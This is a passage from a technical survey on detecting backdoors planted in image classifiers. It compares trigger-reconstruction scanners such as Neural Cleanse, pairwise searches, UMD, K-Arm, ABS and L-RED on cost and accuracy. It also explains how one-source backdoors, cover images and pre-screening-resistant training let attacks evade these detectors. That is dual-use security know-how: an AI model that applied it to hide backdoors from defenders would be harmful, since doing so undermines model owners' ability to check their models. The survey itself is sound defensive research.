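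The two methods differ in their measures of size and their statistical tests as well as their choice of clean pictures. They also search for different kinds of trigger. The pairwise search looked for a change to add to the picture, which is how the researchers had built both triggers, whereas Neural Cleanse looked for a patch that replaces part of it. When Xiang and colleagues implanted a trigger that replaces pixels, the kind Wang and colleagues designed Neural Cleanse to find, their original pairwise search did not work and they needed an extended version. Searching by pairs therefore may not explain the whole gap between 16% and 92%. The fall from 100% to 16% within Neural Cleanse is better evidence about the effect of the number of source classes, because the method stayed the same.

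Every one-source model in the experiment uses the same pair of classes, automobiles and trucks, which look more alike than most pairs. Each group has 25 models, so a difference of one model changes a result by four percentage points.

### Neural Cleanse on 1,376 traffic-sign models

The test by Tang and colleagues is independent of that comparison and much larger. They used the original Neural Cleanse code with its threshold of 2, and the small GTSRB network that Wang and colleagues had used, so unfamiliar settings or a deeper network are unlikely causes of failure. They tested 1,376 models, 32 for each of the 43 possible target labels, with triggers that differed in design and position. In every model, 2% of the training data were poisoned images from one source class and 1% were cover images from two other classes.

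| Anomaly index | Target labels | Clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | 89 | 3,096 |
| 2 or below | 1,287 | 54,696 |

Neural Cleanse flagged the true target label in 89 models, or 6.5%. It also flagged 3,096 clean labels, or 5.4% of them, so only 2.8% of its flags were correct. Assigning the same 3,185 flags to labels at random would have hit about 74 targets. An index above 2 therefore gave practically no information about which label the attacker had chosen.

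Target labels stood out hardly more than clean ones, so there is no reason to think that the backdoor caused the flags. An owner who rejected every model with a flagged label would still have rejected many backdoored ones, because the search flagged more than two labels per model on average.

A different threshold would not have made the method work. Tang and colleagues calculated how many clean labels Neural Cleanse would flag if a user loosened the threshold enough to catch 95% of the target labels. They repeated the calculation for all-to-one backdoors, and did both calculations on CIFAR-10 as well, with 320 models for each kind of backdoor.

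| Dataset | Clean labels flagged, all-to-one backdoor | Clean labels flagged, one source with cover images |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 9.4% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.4% | 92.5% |

A method that ignored the models and flagged 95% of labels at random would score 95% in both columns. The all-to-one results come from the same code and datasets, so they serve as a control and show that the method was working. They are also closer to the original results of Wang and colleagues than to the poor results Qiu and colleagues obtained on deeper networks.

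Tang and colleagues also had an interest in the outcome, since they were proposing their own detector, SCAn. It caught 95% of the target labels while flagging 0.15% of the clean ones on GTSRB and none on CIFAR-10. SCAn needs the model's training images, including the poisoned ones, so a defender who has only the finished model cannot use it instead. The cover images also made the source classes easier to hide in this test than in the one by Xiang and colleagues. That difference is consistent with the lower detection rate, 6.5% against 16% to 64%, but the datasets, triggers and settings also differ, and nobody has varied the cover images alone while measuring how often Neural Cleanse succeeds.

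### Neighbouring cases and recent practice

*Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) tests Neural Cleanse on backdoors that map each class to one of X target labels. With one target, the trigger size Neural Cleanse found for that label was far below the others, and the method identified it. With more targets, the sizes for all labels were similar, so no outlier appeared and Neural Cleanse judged the model clean.

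Dilution would produce this result, because each target receives only some of the source classes and no single stamped trigger moves all pictures to one label. In *DeBackdoor*, Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) instead attribute the failure of outlier tests on all-to-all backdoors to many labels having small triggers, so that none stands out. This explanation requires the search to find those small triggers. If the all-to-all backdoor has selective effects, a search that pools all the other classes should have trouble finding them, for the same reason as with a label-to-label backdoor. Similar trigger sizes across labels fit either explanation, so the experiment is indirect evidence about one-source backdoors.

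When the target depends on the source class, Popovic and colleagues run their search with clean pictures from a single source class, rather than pooling the classes, and look for the pair of classes with the most successful trigger. *DeBackdoor* therefore has no single search for both kinds of backdoor.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also supplies the source class in advance. It tests SmoothInv, Sun and Kolter's reconstruction method, on single-source backdoors, using only pictures from the source class. SmoothInv is considered successful if the reconstructed trigger works much better for the true target than for other labels. The paper acknowledges that a real defender would know neither that the backdoor has a single source nor which class it is. They would have to try every combination of source and target, or use the entire test set, which would take much more computation.

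## Searching every source-target pair and what it costs

A pairwise search avoids the dilution by using clean pictures from one class at a time. To test for a backdoor that turns stop signs into speed-limit signs, the defender takes only clean stop signs and looks for the smallest pattern that makes the model label them "speed limit". The sticker works on all the pictures in this search, as an all-to-one trigger does in a per-label search. The defender does not know which pair the attacker chose, so they must repeat the search for every ordered pair of labels. The order matters because a pattern that turns stop signs into speed-limit signs may not do the reverse.

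### Neural Cleanse with one source class

Wang and colleagues propose this change to Neural Cleanse in a short passage on "partial" backdoors. The formula for stamping the trigger and the loss stay the same, and only the clean pictures differ:

1. Choose a source class s and a different target label t.
2. Take the clean pictures of class s and leave out all others.
3. Adjust the mask and the pattern as before, to minimise the average loss over those pictures.
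4. Record the sum of the mask as the trigger size for the pair (s, t).
5. Repeat this for all K(K−1) pairs and apply the outlier test to the sizes.

They tested the procedure on one backdoor, which mapped one digit to another in an MNIST model, and report that detection and repair succeeded. They give no trigger sizes, anomaly index or running time, and don't mention scanning a clean model the same way. The test shows that a pairwise search can find a label-to-label backdoor in a ten-digit classifier, but it doesn't provide a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

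Xiang, Xiong and Li later came close to testing the same proposal, in a control experiment for their own method, UMD. On CIFAR-10 models, they reconstructed a trigger for each of the 90 pairs and applied an outlier test based on the median absolute deviation directly to the results. The test, set for a false-alarm rate of 5%, flagged all 40 backdoored models but also all 10 clean ones, and changing the alarm limit did not help. They explain that some pairs in a clean model also have small triggers, which an outlier test cannot tell from implanted ones. Unlike the original proposal, the experiment used backdoors with at least two pairs each and searched for a change added to the picture instead of a patch. Even so, the result is reason to doubt that an outlier test designed for K labels will work unchanged on K(K−1) pairs.

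### Growing a change from zero

Xiang and colleagues designed their search for pairs from the start. It has no mask. The candidate trigger is an array v that holds one number for each colour value in the picture, and the defender adds v to the picture and cuts off any result outside the valid range. For a source class s and a target label t, the search runs as follows:

1. Set v to zero everywhere.
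2. Add v to every clean picture of class s and compute the average probability that the model gives to t.
3. Change v by a small step in the direction that raises this average fastest, which is the gradient.
4. Count the share of the pictures that the model now assigns to t. If the share is below a chosen level π, return to step 2.
5. Record the size of v, usually the square root of its summed squares.

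Neural Cleanse finds a pattern that works and then shrinks it, while this search starts with no pattern and stops as soon as enough images have changed class. Its loss has no size penalty, so the defender has no λ to adjust. The search may not find the smallest possible v, but Xiang and colleagues only need the attacked pair's v to be much smaller than those of the other pairs.

The defender still has to choose the step size. Very small steps make the search slow, and very large ones can carry v far past the point where it first reaches π, making the recorded size too big. The program also stops when v reaches a size limit, since π may be unreachable for some pairs. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, with π at 80%, no search hit that limit. Detection did not depend much on π. For the four-pixel triggers with one source class, they detected at least 80% of the models at every value of π they tried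 between 40% and 90%.

Starting from zero also helps detect triggers that are stronger than they need to be. Xiang and colleagues trained 25 models with a chessboard trigger of size 1.2, close to the average pattern size of 1.24 for pairs that nobody had attacked. The attacker's own trigger would not have stood out, but the search returned fainter chessboards with an average size of 0.10, and the method detected all 25 backdoors.

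To handle stickers that replace pixels, Xiang and colleagues' extended version adds v to the output of the network's first convolutional layer instead of to the picture. The other steps are the same. On their original test models, it detected 88% of the four-pixel backdoors and all the chessboard ones, with no false alarms on 25 clean models.

### Judging K(K−1) sizes

Xiang and colleagues take the reciprocal of each size, so an unusually small trigger becomes an unusually large number. They then fit a gamma distribution, a curve for positive values with a long right tail, to describe the reciprocals for pairs that nobody attacked.

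The attacked pairs must not influence this fit. An all-to-one backdoor affects K−1 pairs, so the fit excludes the K−1 largest reciprocals, whether or not the model has a backdoor. With ten labels, this leaves 81 of the 90 values. The fit also allows for the possibility that some of the nine omitted values came from clean pairs. Fitting the curve to all 90 values instead lowered detection from 92% to 48% for the four-pixel triggers, from 92% to 44% for the chessboard with one source class, and from 100% to 52% for the chessboard with nine.

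If G(r) is the fitted probability that a clean pair has a reciprocal no larger than r, then the probability that the largest of K(K−1) clean values exceeds r is

p = 1 − G(r)^(K(K−1)).

The method raises an alarm when p for the largest observed reciprocal is below 5%. The exponent corrects for the number of pairs, since the largest of 90 values will often look extreme if a defender judges it alone. With ten labels, an alarm requires a value that a single clean pair would exceed with a probability of about 1 in 1,750. That probability falls to about 1 in 35,000 with 43 labels and about 1 in 19 million with 1,000 labels. The formula treats the pairs as independent, and it relies on the far tail of a gamma distribution fitted to values that mostly lie far from that tail. The more labels a model has, the more the result depends on whether the tail has the right shape.

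### The number of searches

With K labels, searching every source-target pair takes K(K−1) searches, because each source has K−1 possible targets. Searching once per label takes K searches, so the pairwise method runs K−1 times as many.

Wang and colleagues timed the per-label search on their YouTube Face model. On one Nvidia Titan X graphics processor, a search took 14.6 seconds on average, and all 1,283 searches took 5.2 hours. The 5.2 hours is the only measured total. The other totals in the table, including all the pairwise times, are calculated by assuming 14.6 seconds per search.

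| Labels | Per-label searches | Time | Pairwise searches | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.4 minutes | 90 | 22 minutes |
| 43 | 43 | 10 minutes | 1,806 | 7.3 hours |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.1 hours | 999,000 | 169 days |
| 1,283 | 1,283 | 5.2 hours | 1,644,806 | 278 days |

The extra search time is a minor inconvenience for a small classifier, but for a face-recognition model it extends the work from an afternoon to most of a year.

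Larger networks and images make each search slower. The YouTube Face model has eight layers and takes images of 55 by 47 pixels. The Trojan models have 16 layers, 2,622 labels and images of 224 by 224 pixels, and Wang and colleagues report that a per-label scan of such a model can take up to 17 days. That is about 560 seconds per label, 38 times as long as for YouTube Face. At the same rate, scanning every source-target pair would take 122 years.

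Each pair can be searched independently, so a defender with 100 processors could finish the 278-day scan in about 2.8 days, but would pay for the same amount of computation. A faster processor shortens the times in both columns by the same factor. A program can also optimise triggers for several pairs at once by sending their pictures through the network in one batch, which helps if a single search leaves much of the processor idle.

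### When a pairwise search costs no more

Xiang and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that searching every pair takes the same amount of computation as searching every label. They count back-propagations, the passes through the network that compute how the output responds to each input value. Suppose there are K classes, the defender has N clean pictures per class, and every search takes T steps. Each step of a per-label search uses the pictures of K−1 classes, while each step of a pairwise search uses the pictures of one. A pairwise search therefore needs 1/(K−1) as many back-propagations, but there are K−1 times as many searches, so both scans need 2NTK(K−1) back-propagations in total.

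Xiang and colleagues timed both methods on the CIFAR-10 models with four-pixel triggers and one source class. The pairwise scan took 698 seconds on average for 90 searches, or about 8 seconds each. Their version of Neural Cleanse took 912 seconds for 10 per-label searches, or about 91 seconds each. The pairwise scan therefore took 23% less time even though it ran nine times as many searches. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the per-label searches needing more steps, because a pattern that moves nine classes is harder to find than one that moves a single class.

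The two estimates differ because they make different assumptions about how many pictures a search uses. If a pairwise search uses n pictures at each step and a per-label search uses B, and both take the same number of steps, the pairwise scan costs

(K−1) · n / B

times as much. With B = (K−1)n, as Xiang and colleagues assume, the ratio is 1. With B = n, it is K−1, as in the table.

With ten labels, the per-label search can reasonably use every clean picture at each step. In a model with 1,000 labels and 10 clean pictures per class, each step would pass 9,990 pictures through the network, so a defender would probably use a sample instead. If 100 pictures were enough, the pairwise scan would take about 100 times as much computation as the per-label search.

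The timing of the YouTube Face search also suggests that each step used only a sample of the training pictures. The search took 14.6 seconds, which is hardly enough time to send all 375,645 pictures through the network at every step. If each step already used a small batch, restricting the batch to one person's face would save little time, and 278 days would be a fair estimate for that setup. The nearly equal times on CIFAR-10 do not show that a pairwise scan of a model with 1,000 labels is practical.

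### Whether halving the classes would help

Wang and colleagues write that a pairwise search increases computation by a factor of N, the number of labels, and that a divide-and-conquer algorithm can reduce this factor to log N. They do not describe the algorithm, and they leave its detailed evaluation to future work. Yao (2020), one of Wang's coauthors, repeats the descriptions of the pairwise search and the MNIST test in a doctoral thesis, *Practical Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning Systems*. The thesis omits both estimates and adds no evaluation, but it lists the computation needed for reconstruction on large models as a limitation of the method.

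Searching groups of source classes instead of single pairs would save a lot of time if it worked. In one version, the defender takes each target label in turn, splits the possible source classes into two groups and searches for one trigger per group. The defender then keeps the group with the suspiciously small trigger and splits it again. For 1,283 labels, 11 rounds of splitting are enough to isolate one source class. With two searches per round, scanning every target label would need about 28,000 searches. At 14.6 seconds each, they would take 4.8 days, compared with 278 days for all pairs.

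Laboratories use a similar scheme to test pooled blood samples, which works because one infected sample makes the whole pool positive. But one backdoored class doesn't make the trigger for a whole group small, because that trigger must be at least as large as the hardest class to move requires, as in a per-label search.

Suppose that in a clean model, turning yield, stop, warning and no-entry signs into speed-limit signs takes patterns of size 40, 60, 55 and 70. The attacker's sticker reduces the size for stop signs from 60 to 16. A pattern for all four classes still needs a size of at least 70. For the group of yield and stop signs, the lower limit falls from 60 to 40, an ordinary size for a clean pair. The 16 appears only when the group contains stop signs alone, and by then the defender is running a pairwise search, because the earlier rounds gave no clue about which group to test.

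Lowering the success threshold has the same drawback as in a per-label search. With four classes of equal size, a 25% threshold would let the sticker alone qualify, but a clean group could also qualify through the class that is easiest to flip. The optimiser also has to find a pattern that helps only a quarter of the pictures, while the gradients from the other three quarters point in different directions.

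Splitting the target labels into groups instead avoids the problem of the most resistant class. A pattern that sends stop signs to any of 20 labels never has to be larger than the smallest pattern for one of those labels, so the sticker's size of 16 remains an upper limit for any group that contains "speed limit". However, clean groups may also need smaller patterns, because different stop signs can go to different labels in the group. Experiments would have to show whether the gap between clean and backdoored groups remains large enough.

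Halving the source classes is more promising when a backdoor has many sources, because some groups may consist almost entirely of affected classes. It is least promising for a label-to-label backdoor, the case that requires a pairwise search.

### Several pairs with one trigger

Besides looking for the smallest trigger, a detector can compare the triggers found for different pairs. If one sticker turns stop signs into speed-limit signs and yield signs into warning signs, the searches for both pairs should find similar patterns, and each pattern should also work on the other pair. UMD, a method by Xiang, Xiong and Li, uses this to find backdoors with any number of source classes and any assignment of targets.

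The defender first searches for a trigger for every ordered pair of source and target labels. The defender then stamps the trigger found for one pair on clean pictures from the source class of a second pair, and records the share that the model assigns to the second pair's target. Xiang, Xiong and Li call this share transferability. With 43 labels there are about 3.3 million such shares, but computing them requires no further optimisation, only classifying the stamped pictures and counting the labels.

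UMD then chooses a set of pairs whose triggers work on one another and not on the rest. To score a candidate set, it averages each pair's transferability to and from the other members and takes the lowest of these averages. It then subtracts the highest average transferability from the set to any pair outside it. This subtraction lowers the score of a set that leaves out a genuine backdoor pair, because the set's triggers work on that pair too. Without it, the best set would usually be the two pairs with the strongest mutual transfer, even if the backdoor had ten pairs. UMD starts with two pairs, adds one at a time without repeating a source class, and keeps the set with the best score.

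Xiang, Xiong and Li prove that if a backdoor always succeeds and reconstruction is perfect, a trigger from one backdoor pair transfers to another backdoor pair at least as well as to a pair outside the backdoor. Real triggers and searches don't meet either condition, so the theorem explains why the method can work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

UMD selects a set of pairs even in clean models, so it must still test whether the triggers in that set are unusually small. It compares the set's median reciprocal trigger size with the median and spread of the reciprocal sizes for all other pairs. Using the set's median reduces the influence of one clean pair that happens to have a small trigger. The alarm limit also rises with the number of pairs, from about 3.2 scaled deviations for 10 labels to about 4.0 for 43. A fixed limit of 2 would be far too low, because about 41 of the 1,806 pairs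 in a clean 43-label model would exceed it if the values were normally distributed.

The table compares UMD with Neural Cleanse and with the earlier pairwise search by Xiang and colleagues. Imagenette consists of ten classes of photographs from ImageNet. The detection rates are averages over all-to-one backdoors, all-to-all backdoors with random targets, and three sizes in between, with up to 20 models of each kind.

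| Dataset | Method | Backdoored models detected | False alarms on clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 labels | Neural Cleanse | 31% | 40% |
| | Earlier pairwise search | 41% | 30% |
| | UMD | 91% | 10% |
| GTSRB, 43 labels | Neural Cleanse | 42% | 10% |
| | Earlier pairwise search | 51% | 80% |
| | UMD | 91% | 10% |
| Imagenette, 10 labels | Neural Cleanse | 30% | 10% |
| | Earlier pairwise search | 27% | 20% |
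| | UMD | 85% | 20% |

Part of UMD's advantage comes from running two kinds of search. Most of the test groups mixed patch triggers with triggers added to the whole picture. UMD ran both the patch search of Neural Cleanse and the additive search of the earlier method on every pair, and raised an alarm if either result was suspicious. Each of the other methods ran only its own search. Running both searches doubles the total number, to 3,612 for GTSRB.

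That does not explain the earlier method's false alarms, which occurred in models with no trigger. The method raised no false alarms on 25 clean CIFAR-10 models in 2020, but here it wrongly flagged 30% of the clean CIFAR-10 models and 80% of the clean GTSRB ones. The two studies share a first author, so it is less likely than usual that the rival method was badly configured. UMD exceeded its intended false-alarm rate of 5% on all three datasets, although its 10% rate on CIFAR-10 was a single error in ten clean models.

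In the models it correctly flagged, UMD identified between 65% and 100% of the attacked pairs on average, depending on the dataset and the kind of backdoor. With a small extension, it can also look for several backdoors with separate triggers. In ten CIFAR-10 models with three all-to-one backdoors each, it found 28 of the 30 triggers and reported two that were not there.

UMD always selects at least two source-target pairs, but a label-to-label backdoor has only one. UMD still detected 8 of 10 such backdoors on CIFAR-10. Xiang, Xiong and Li attribute this to collateral damage, which they call almost inevitable and which creates additional backdoor pairs. If an attacker uses cover images to confine the backdoor to one pair, UMD may have no second pair to match, so the 80% detection rate may not hold.

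### Clean pictures of every class

A per-label search can still run when the clean set lacks a few classes, because it can use images from the other classes. A pairwise search needs clean images from each source class it tests. In a 43-label model, a defender with no clean stop signs cannot test any of the 42 pairs that have stop signs as the source, and the attacker's pair may be one of them.

The search needs only a modest number of pictures per class. Xiang and colleagues repeated it on the four-pixel models with 5 to 100 clean pictures per class. Ten per class were enough to detect more than 80% of the backdoors, and the detection rate levelled off at a high value once there were more than 25. Ten pictures per class means 100 in total for a ten-label model, but 12,830 for a model with 1,283 labels. The PubFig test set has only ten pictures per person, so a defender who wanted 25 would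 need another source.

The pictures do not have to be labelled. Xiang and colleagues suggest sorting unlabelled pictures by the class the model predicts, which should work if the model classifies clean inputs accurately.

Xiang, Xiong and Li found that UMD worked better with fewer pictures than the earlier method's default, as long as there was more than one. Adding pictures forces the pattern to work on the class as a whole, which makes clean pairs harder to move and should help a method that compares sizes. But a pattern fitted to many pictures can pick up general features of the target class, and these also transfer between clean pairs, especially pairs with the same target.

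The suggested starting point is about 15 pictures per class, and the defender halves that number if too many pairs of triggers transfer to each other. Each halving means running all K(K−1) searches again.

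## Reducing the number of searches

A full pairwise scan searches every source-target pair equally thoroughly, although at most a few pairs carry a backdoor. A defender can save time by ending most searches early, giving more time to promising pairs, ruling out pairs before searching, or using a method that doesn't search pair by pair. Each shortcut can miss the attacked pair, and a label-to-label backdoor may leave only one pair with an unusually small trigger. An all-to-one backdoor leaves K−1 such pairs, so a scanner can drop many of them and still find the backdoor.

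### Stopping early

Wang and colleagues noticed that a search finds a rough trigger in its first few steps and then mostly refines it. For models with many labels, they therefore run a short search for every label, then a full search only for the labels with the smallest masks after the short search.

They tested this on the YouTube Face model, which has 1,283 labels. After each step, they listed the 100 labels with the smallest masks. They ended the short searches once each list had shared more than 50 labels with the previous one for ten steps in a row. The short searches took 35 minutes. They then ran full searches for the 100 listed labels and for another 100 chosen at random, which showed how much the trigger sizes of ordinary labels vary. These 200 full searches took 44 minutes, so the whole scan took 1.3 hours instead of 5.2.

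The short version gave almost the same result as the full scan. The target label's anomaly index was 3.92, compared with 3.91 in the full scan, and the short version wrongly flagged 9 clean labels instead of 23. But the test covered only one model, which had an all-to-one backdoor, and it used per-label searches, which usually miss a backdoor with one source class however long they run.

Applying the short stage to pairs would cover one-source backdoors again, but it would take 1,282 times as long, or about 31 days instead of 35 minutes at the measured speed. If the defender then kept the same share of candidates as Wang and colleagues, 7.8%, the full searches would add another 20 days. The total of about 51 days is much less than 278 days, but early stopping only shortens each search, and the number of searches still grows with the square of the number of labels.

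The short stage can also drop the right candidate. Shen and colleagues, who call this method pre-selection, show a TrojAI model with 14 labels and an all-to-one backdoor. After ten steps, the trigger for the true target was still larger than those for most other labels, so a scanner that kept only the five labels with the smallest triggers would have discarded it. In another model, the target's trigger was larger than many others until the fifth round of optimisation. The defender cannot tell from the first few steps that the ranking is still wrong.

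### Returning to candidates that fell behind

K-Arm, the method Shen and colleagues propose, postpones the decision by dividing the work into short turns and choosing before each turn which candidate to work on. A candidate that starts badly can therefore catch up later. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler must learn which of several slot machines pays best while spending as little as possible on the others.

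For a model with N labels, K-Arm has N candidates for all-to-one backdoors, each using clean pictures from every class except the target, and N(N−1) candidates for label-to-label backdoors, each using pictures of one class. Together these make

N + N(N−1) = N²

candidates, or 529 for a model with 23 labels.

A turn uses the same mask, pattern and loss as Neural Cleanse. It ends when the trigger works on at least 99% of the pictures and is smaller than the one from the candidate's previous turn, or when ten passes over the pictures have produced no such trigger. Every candidate first gets two turns, called the warm-up. After that, K-Arm draws a random number before each turn. With probability 0.3, it picks any candidate at random, and otherwise it picks the one with the highest score:

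score = (first size − current size) / time spent + 100,000 / current size.

The first part rewards a trigger that has been shrinking quickly. The printed formula subtracts the sizes in the opposite order, which would penalise shrinking, but the paper's explanation makes clear that shrinking should raise the score. The second part rewards a trigger that is already small, and it matters more later on. A trigger of size 2,000 adds 50 to the score, and one of size 200 adds 500. The scan ends when a trigger is small enough or the time runs out. For TrojAI models, K-Arm raises an alarm if the smallest trigger is smaller than 300.

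Shen and colleagues tracked the true target in 100 backdoored models from each of the first four TrojAI rounds. The trigger reconstructed for that target was the smallest in only 60% to 70% of the models after the warm-up, but in about 90% by the end of the scan. The share levelled off at a different point in each round, so no fixed length of warm-up would have suited all four. A warm-up of 20 turns would also have required hundreds of passes over the pictures for every candidate.

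In the remaining 10% or so, the true target never came first, possibly because of how K-Arm scores pairs. If a clean pair reaches a small trigger and then stops improving, the first part of its score fades but the second part stays, so K-Arm can keep selecting it. The random choices are meant to prevent this, but with 529 candidates, a particular neglected pair has a chance of only 0.3/529, or about 1 in 1,760, of being picked at random in any turn. With 20 candidates, the chance would be 1 in 67, so random choice is a useful safeguard only when something else has already shortened the list.

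### Ruling out pairs before the search

The warm-up also limits how much time K-Arm can save. For N labels it takes 2N² turns, or 1,058 for 23 labels and two million for 1,000, however quickly the true target stands out afterwards. The later stage concentrates on a few promising candidates, so its length doesn't have to grow in the same way. According to Shen and colleagues' analysis, the warm-up takes most of the time when there are many candidates.

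They therefore remove most candidates before the search, using only the model's logits on clean pictures. A network trained on poisoned stop signs learns to respond to the sticker, but it also learns some connection between the features of a stop sign and the label "speed limit". On a clean stop sign, "stop" still has the largest logit, but "speed limit" tends to rank higher than it would without the poisoning.

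The rule keeps a label-to-label pair if the target's logit ranks in the top 25% across labels for at least 90% of the clean source pictures. The defender can check all pairs by passing each clean picture through the network once. The rule suits one-source backdoors because it is applied to each source class separately. For all-to-one candidates, which pool the classes, the target's logit needs to rank in the top 25% for only 65% of the pictures.

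A simple count shows how many pairs can pass. Each picture of a stop sign has room for K/4 labels in its top quarter. A target needs a place there in 90% of the pictures, so the number of targets that can pass for one source class is at most

(K/4) / 0.9 ≈ 0.28 K.

The rule therefore guarantees that at most about 28% of the pairs remain, whatever the model. On the YouTube Face model, that could still leave 457,000 pairs. Searching them all in full would take 77 days, and even the short stage of Neural Cleanse would take almost nine days.

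Any saving beyond that depends on the model. The list would be close to the limit if all stop signs produced nearly the same ranking, but very short if a different set of labels filled the top quarter for each stop sign, because hardly any target would then reach 90%. On the TrojAI models, pre-screening shortened the whole scan by a factor of 10 to 15. The guaranteed cut accounts for a factor of less than four, so most of the saving came from how those networks ranked their labels.

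The rule is less informative when there are few labels. With five labels, the top quarter is barely more than one place, and the correct label normally takes it. The pairs that pass are also likely to include classes that look alike, since an image of one produces a high logit for the other even without an attack. Pre-screening saves time by removing many pairs, but it may keep those most likely to cause a false alarm.

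Its other weakness is that an attacker may know the rule. Shen and colleagues tested K-Arm on CIFAR-10 models made to resist pre-screening to different degrees. With the weakest resistance, K-Arm still detected every backdoor. With stronger resistance, detection fell to 70% and then 40%, but accuracy on clean pictures also fell, from 80.0% for models without this resistance to 71.4% and then 65.5%. An owner who knew the model's normal accuracy would probably notice such a loss. The paper leaves open whether an attacker could evade the scheduler or the trigger search itself.

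### Results on four TrojAI rounds

The largest comparison of these shortcuts covers 3,231 models from the training sets of TrojAI rounds 1 to 4. It includes Neural Cleanse, pre-selection, K-Arm, and *ABS* (2019), by Liu, Lee and colleagues, which starts from individual neurons instead of labels. The backdoors had polygon triggers and were either all-to-one or label-to-label. All methods ran on the same kind of graphics processor. The table gives the share of models classified correctly and the average time per model. K-Arm ran without its optional symmetry check, which is meant to reduce false alarms.

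| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 72%, 624 s | over 30,000 s | over 30,000 s | over 30,000 s |
| Pre-selection | 71%, 508 s | 51%, 3,708 s | 58%, 3,483 s | 55%, 3,210 s |
| ABS | 67%, 543 s | 62%, 1,527 s | 71%, 1,435 s | 79%, 525 s |
| K-Arm | 90%, 276 s | 76%, 1,957 s | 79%, 1,740 s | 82%, 1,624 s |
| K-Arm with pre-screening | not given | 75%, 141 s | 79%, 166 s | 80%, 111 s |

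The paper's table lists an accuracy for Neural Cleanse only in round 1, where the models had five labels. In later rounds, Neural Cleanse needed more than eight hours per model, and it could not finish one model with 23 labels in 15 hours. The text gives an average accuracy of 57% for these rounds but no individual results.

Pre-selection kept the best 20% of the candidates in rounds 2 to 4. It cut the time to about an hour, but it was not much more accurate than guessing. K-Arm took roughly half as long and was far more accurate, which supports returning to candidates that fell behind. Pre-screening then reduced the time to two or three minutes and lowered accuracy by at most two points, so it can't have discarded the attacked pair very often.

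Accuracy overstates how well some of these methods work. Shen and colleagues left out backdoored models with filter triggers but kept all the clean ones, so a detector that labeled most models clean could score well above 50%. ABS classified 79% of the round 4 models correctly, but its AUROC was 0.55, barely better than guessing. K-Arm with pre-screening had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.80 in rounds 2 to 4.

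The choice of candidates may not explain all of K-Arm's lead. An outlier test on a five-label model has only five trigger sizes to compare, while K-Arm uses a fixed size limit of 300. Shen and colleagues examined different limits on 40 round 2 models, already knowing which had backdoors. A defender without such examples would have to guess a suitable limit. They also point out that Neural Cleanse spends so long on clean labels that it finds small natural triggers for them. Spending less time on those labels avoids some false alarms and saves some computation.

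K-Arm considers label-to-label backdoors by design, because its candidates include every pair of labels. But the results combine these backdoors with all-to-one ones, so the 80% accuracy doesn't measure how often K-Arm detects label-to-label backdoors.

### Starting from neurons

ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) chooses which triggers to search for by testing individual neurons, instead of searching once per label. It passes clean pictures through the model, raises the output of one neuron at a time, and records how the logits change. If raising a neuron's output consistently pushes the pictures toward one label, ABS treats that neuron as possibly compromised. It then reconstructs a trigger that strongly activates the most suspicious neurons, and flags the model if the trigger changes the labels of clean pictures as expected. The number of searches depends on how many neurons the defender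 selects, which can stay the same as the number of labels grows.

Liu and colleagues report that ABS detected over 90% of backdoors in most of their tests, on six datasets, with only one clean picture per label. It did much worse in the TrojAI comparison. Shen and colleagues selected the ten most suspicious neurons in each model, but they report that in one backdoored model the neuron the attack had compromised ranked 134th, so the search for a trigger never reached it. ABS has the same weakness as pre-selection, since an early ranking determines where the compute-intensive search is run.

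The ranking is harder to get right for a label-to-label backdoor. A neuron that responds to the sticker alone will push pictures of many classes toward "speed limit". But if cover images have taught the network to combine the sticker with the features of a stop sign, raising a neuron's activation may have that effect only on stop signs. Shen and colleagues describe ABS as suitable for both kinds of backdoor, but it missed many one-source backdoors in a test, described below, where these were counted separately.

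### One search for the whole model

In *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks*, Harikumar, Le and colleagues (2020) describe the Scalable Trojan Scanner, which runs a single search however many labels the model has. An all-to-one trigger makes the model give nearly the same output for every picture, so the scanner looks for a small patch that makes the model's probabilities for different pictures as similar as possible. This search doesn't need a candidate label, and its result shows which label the model assigns to pictures with the patch.

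The method then measures how varied the predicted labels are after the patch has been added, using entropy:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of pictures that the model assigns to label i. If all pictures go to one label, the entropy is zero. If a trigger works on 99% of the pictures and the rest are spread evenly over the other labels, it is 0.135 for 43 labels, and Harikumar and colleagues use that value as the alarm limit. They derive it from the number of labels and the assumed success rate, so the defender doesn't have to compare trigger sizes.

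They trained 50 clean and 50 backdoored models on each of GTSRB and CIFAR-10, using a small network and triggers from 2 by 2 to 8 by 8 pixels. The entropy on GTSRB was at least 4.85 for clean models and at most 0.011 for backdoored ones, and the method made no errors on either dataset. Scanning ten GTSRB models took about 2 hours, compared with more than 9 for Neural Cleanse. These times work out to about 12 minutes per search for the method and about 75 seconds for Neural Cleanse, so the total time fell by much less than the number of searches, which went from 43 per model to one.

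All the backdoors were all-to-one, and the method depends on that. Suppose a GTSRB model has the same number of test pictures for each of its 43 labels and classifies them all correctly. The entropy of its predicted labels is log₂ 43, or 5.43. A sticker that only turns stop signs into speed-limit signs lowers it to 5.38, still far above the limit of 0.135. There is also little to guide the search to the sticker, because only about 0.1% of all pairs of pictures get the same label with it but different labels without it.

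Running the same search on stop signs alone would not help, because the model already gives clean stop signs nearly the same output and an empty patch would be the best solution. A defender could instead search for the smallest patch that moves all stop signs to any one other label. This would take one search per source class, or K in total. Harikumar and colleagues did not test this approach. Clean classes would also need smaller patches, since each could move to whichever label is easiest to reach.

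### Learning the source class during the search

A per-label search can also try to work out which classes the trigger affects. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *L-RED*, run one search per target label with pictures from all the other classes, but give each class a weight that changes as the search proceeds. Like their earlier pairwise search, it starts with no pattern and adds small changes to the picture's colour values:

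1. Give all possible source classes the same weight.
2. Change the pattern by a small step that makes the target more probable, with each class counting according to its weight.
3. For each class s, measure q(s), the share of its pictures that now go to the target.
4. Average these shares using the current weights. If the result, Q, is at least 90%, stop and record the size of the pattern.
5. Otherwise, make the weight of each class proportional to exp(q(s)/T), where T = −log Q, and return to step 2.

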